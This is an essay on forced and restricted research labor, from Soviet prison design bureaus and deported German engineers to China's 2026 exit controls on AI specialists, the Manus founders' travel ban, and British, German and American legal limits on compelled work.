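Soviet police arrested the rocket engineer Sergei Korolev in June 1938, and he spent several months at a gold mine in the far northeast, where he lost teeth to scurvy. Andrei Tupolev, the Soviet Union's best-known aircraft designer, had been in custody since October 1937. The secret police put him to work in a prison design bureau in Moscow and asked him which engineers he wanted. According to his colleague Leonid Kerber, Tupolev named only people he believed were already prisoners, because he feared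 getting others arrested. Korolev joined the bureau in 1940.

Imprisoned engineers designed two of the main Soviet bombers of the Second World War, Tupolev's Tu-2 and Vladimir Petlyakov's Pe-2. Factories built more than 11,000 Pe-2s. This is good evidence that prisoners can do excellent engineering, but they had more than fear to motivate them. They ate far better than camp laborers and worked beside old colleagues. They could also hope for release if their aircraft flew, a reward that a government can offer only to people it has locked up. Petlyakov went free in 1940, Tupolev in 1941 and Korolev in 1944.

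The same engineers would probably have achieved more if they had been free. Tupolev's team lost more than a year to the arrests. In January 1938 the police shot the two men who ran the rocket research institute where Korolev worked. Korolev built the rocket that launched the first satellite in 1957, long after his release. The historian Asif Siddiqi, in *Scientists and Specialists in the Gulag* (2015), places the prison laboratories in the wider history of how the Soviet state treated its specialists, including those it killed.

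Medical research in the camps went worse. The historian Golfo Alexopoulos found in declassified archives that camp conditions distorted the research because prisoners had to produce work that pleased their administrators (abstract reproduced in timallenmdjd 2018). A test flight soon exposes a bad aircraft, but a camp administrator could not check a medical finding so easily. AI research includes both work that is easy to check and work that is not. Supervisors can measure how well a model writes code, but frightened researchers might run weak safety tests and report that the model had passed.

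### German specialists in Soviet hands

Early on October 22, 1946, Soviet troops and police woke more than 2,000 German specialists in the Soviet occupation zone and put them and about 4,000 relatives on trains to the Soviet Union. The largest group of rocket engineers, under Helmut Gröttrup, ended up on an island in a lake northwest of Moscow.

Soviet designers gave Gröttrup's group problems to solve but told it little about their own work, because the Germans would one day go home. None of the missiles the group designed went into production. In *Challenge to Apollo* (2000), his history of the Soviet space program, Siddiqi concluded that Korolev's team made very little use of German expertise after 1947. A nationalized project that held researchers against their will would also be unable to safely tell them everything they needed to know.

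Forced research went much better at Sukhumi, on the Black Sea. Max Steenbeck and Gernot Zippe, whom Soviet officials had recruited from detention camps, helped develop an efficient centrifuge for enriching uranium. Zippe returned home in 1956, after the Soviet Union had held him for about a decade, and soon rebuilt the machine from memory at the University of Virginia.

### What Beijing has published

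On July 31, 2026, China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a regulation on exit and entry that took effect on September 15. Under Article 4, the commerce ministry or another national department may forbid a citizen to leave the country if she has violated rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger "national industrial security or technological security", as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026). The clause sets no time limit, although bans on two other grounds in the same article last between six months and three years. Officials must give the citizen written reasons and tell her how to seek redress, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

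Prior (2026), in *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms*, writes that the restrictions target people who work on batteries, rare earths and AI. But Article 4 names no industry. Song and Guan (2026), writing for a Chinese law firm, stress that Article 4 requires a violation, so officials may not use it against someone solely because of her occupation or employer. CISTEC, a Japanese organization that studies trade controls, reads it more broadly in *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), as a clear basis for stopping people who may threaten national security even if they have not broken a particular export rule.

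The wording supports Song and Guan, but their reading gives an AI researcher little protection. Article 4 covers violations of "other regulations" as well as export rules. China's 2012 exit law, which is still in force, also lets national departments stop anyone who may endanger national security and interests from leaving.

Another set of rules, in force since July 1, 2026, covers investment abroad. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes a passage restricting companies from sending technical staff across borders.

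Beijing says that the exit regulation protects travelers' rights as well as national sovereignty, security and development interests. Much of it is unrelated to technology and covers travel warnings, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents (the Shanghai government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026)). China's internet regulator has said that the measures target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travelers (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)). But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, told AFP that officials can define such offenses vaguely and that outsiders will learn how far the power extends only from actual cases (The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026)).

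### What unnamed sources report

On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that some founders, researchers and executives at private Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad. These controls, which do not appear in the regulation, are the ones aimed most directly at AI specialists. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, and neither the companies nor the industry ministry responded to requests for comment. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and executives of state companies in this way. According to ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026), which carried the story, officials were now also choosing people at private firms for their individual importance and not just for their rank or employer. The technology site The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had also been asked for their passports, as Prior notes.

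On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), two sources said agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese account, adds Bloomberg's caveats that this is not a blanket ban and may not apply to every restricted specialist's family.

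If these reports are right, officials are relying on something other than Article 4, which requires a violation and does not mention relatives. Song and Guan also write that the regulation creates no new system of exit approvals. A researcher who needs approval may therefore have no published decision to challenge.

These controls could drive away some of the people they are meant to keep. Bloomberg suggested that ambitious engineers might go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important.

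### The Manus affair

A start-up with offices in Beijing and Wuhan developed Manus, an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. In the summer of 2025 the company moved to Singapore and laid off staff in China. Meta bought it that December for $2 billion. Chinese officials soon announced a review, noting that the start-up still relied on Chinese talent and technology (Fortune, 2026).

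In March 2026 the state planning commission summoned two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing. Both were based in Singapore. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and then told them not to leave China, according to the Financial Times, which cited three people with knowledge of the matter (Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026)). They could still travel within the country (Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026)).

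Beijing blocked the sale in April, and in August Manus told users it was becoming independent again, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). The block alone might have led Meta to give up the company, even if the founders had been free to travel, so it is hard to say how much their confinement contributed to the outcome.

None of these measures assigns a researcher to a job. Under China's Labor Contract Law, an employee can normally quit with 30 days' written notice. A noncompete agreement can then bar her from working for competitors for up to two years, but her old employer has to pay her while it does. Another Chinese law lets officials assign work once the state orders a defense mobilization. They can call on men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55 to support the armed forces, deal with war damage or help keep order. There are no reports of China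 using that law on AI researchers. Its current controls resemble the American detention of Qian Xuesen, which kept a scientist in the country without getting any work from him.

### Britain's wartime labor powers

On May 22, 1940, with German forces advancing across France, the British Parliament passed a law in a single day that let the government require people to place "themselves, their services, and their property" at its disposal. Ernest Bevin, a union leader who had just become minister of labor, could then direct almost anyone to any job. Those who refused could be fined or imprisoned.

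From March 1941, workers in essential industries could not quit or be dismissed without an official's consent. Employers had to guarantee them a minimum wage, and workers could appeal to a local board. The orders imposing these rules eventually covered about eight million people. Bevin preferred persuasion and at first seldom ordered individuals to take particular jobs. But from December 1943 he used a ballot to send about one in ten young conscripts to the coal mines instead of the armed forces.

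During the Second World War, Britain placed scientists in war work mainly through a national register of people with technical skills. The novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a scientist, helped match scientists with jobs. Most of the scientists wanted to help defeat Germany, so the success of British radar and codebreaking is poor evidence that compulsion improves research.

The British government revived some hiring controls in 1947, in peacetime, and dropped them in 1950 after ordering very few people into jobs. Roosevelt had cited Britain as a model for the American bills of 1944 and 1945, but they never became law.

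### Germany's written limits

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, sets the rules for civilian conscription. Article 12 forbids forcing anyone into particular work, except traditional public duties that apply equally to all and work during a court-ordered detention. Article 12a, which parliament added in 1968, allows more compulsion in a "state of defense". Parliament can declare one only if an armed attack on Germany is under way or imminent, and the declaration normally needs two-thirds of the votes cast in the Bundestag and the consent of the second chamber.

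By law, the government may then assign men who are liable for military service but not called up to civilian work for defense, including supplying the armed forces. It may assign women aged 18 to 55 to medical work if there are too few volunteers. If volunteers cannot meet the need for labor in defense work, a law may also limit Germans' right to leave their jobs. Some of these powers can start earlier, in a "state of tension", but only after another two-thirds vote. Germany has never declared either state.

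Suppose a company in Munich builds AI for German military drones. In a state of defense, the government could assign a male engineer to the company and stop his German colleagues, men or women, from quitting. A French colleague could still leave, because the limit on quitting applies only to Germans. The government could do none of this if Germany were merely falling behind in AI and no attack were expected.

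### What American law does differently

American courts can strike down an act of Congress that violates the Thirteenth Amendment. British courts could not have struck down the 1940 act, Soviet courts had no such power over national laws, and Chinese courts do not have it today. German courts can strike down statutes, but the German constitution expressly permits some compelled work. An American government that wanted similar powers would have to amend the Constitution or persuade judges to extend the civic-duty exception. The German constitution also specifies who may be compelled, for what work and after which vote, while American judges would have to decide those questions during a crisis.

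Tupolev and Korolev were formally convicts, and the Thirteenth Amendment lets prisons make convicts work. An American prison could therefore make a researcher work if she had actually stolen trade secrets, but under *Bailey v. Alabama* it could not do so if her only crime was refusing to work.

The American rules on leaving the country are closer to China's. Cold War regulations still in force let officials stop a foreign researcher from leaving because of her scientific training alone, without the violation that Article 4 requires. But these regulations do not cover American citizens, whereas China's exit bans apply mainly to Chinese citizens. An American whose passport was revoked could also challenge the decision before an independent judge.
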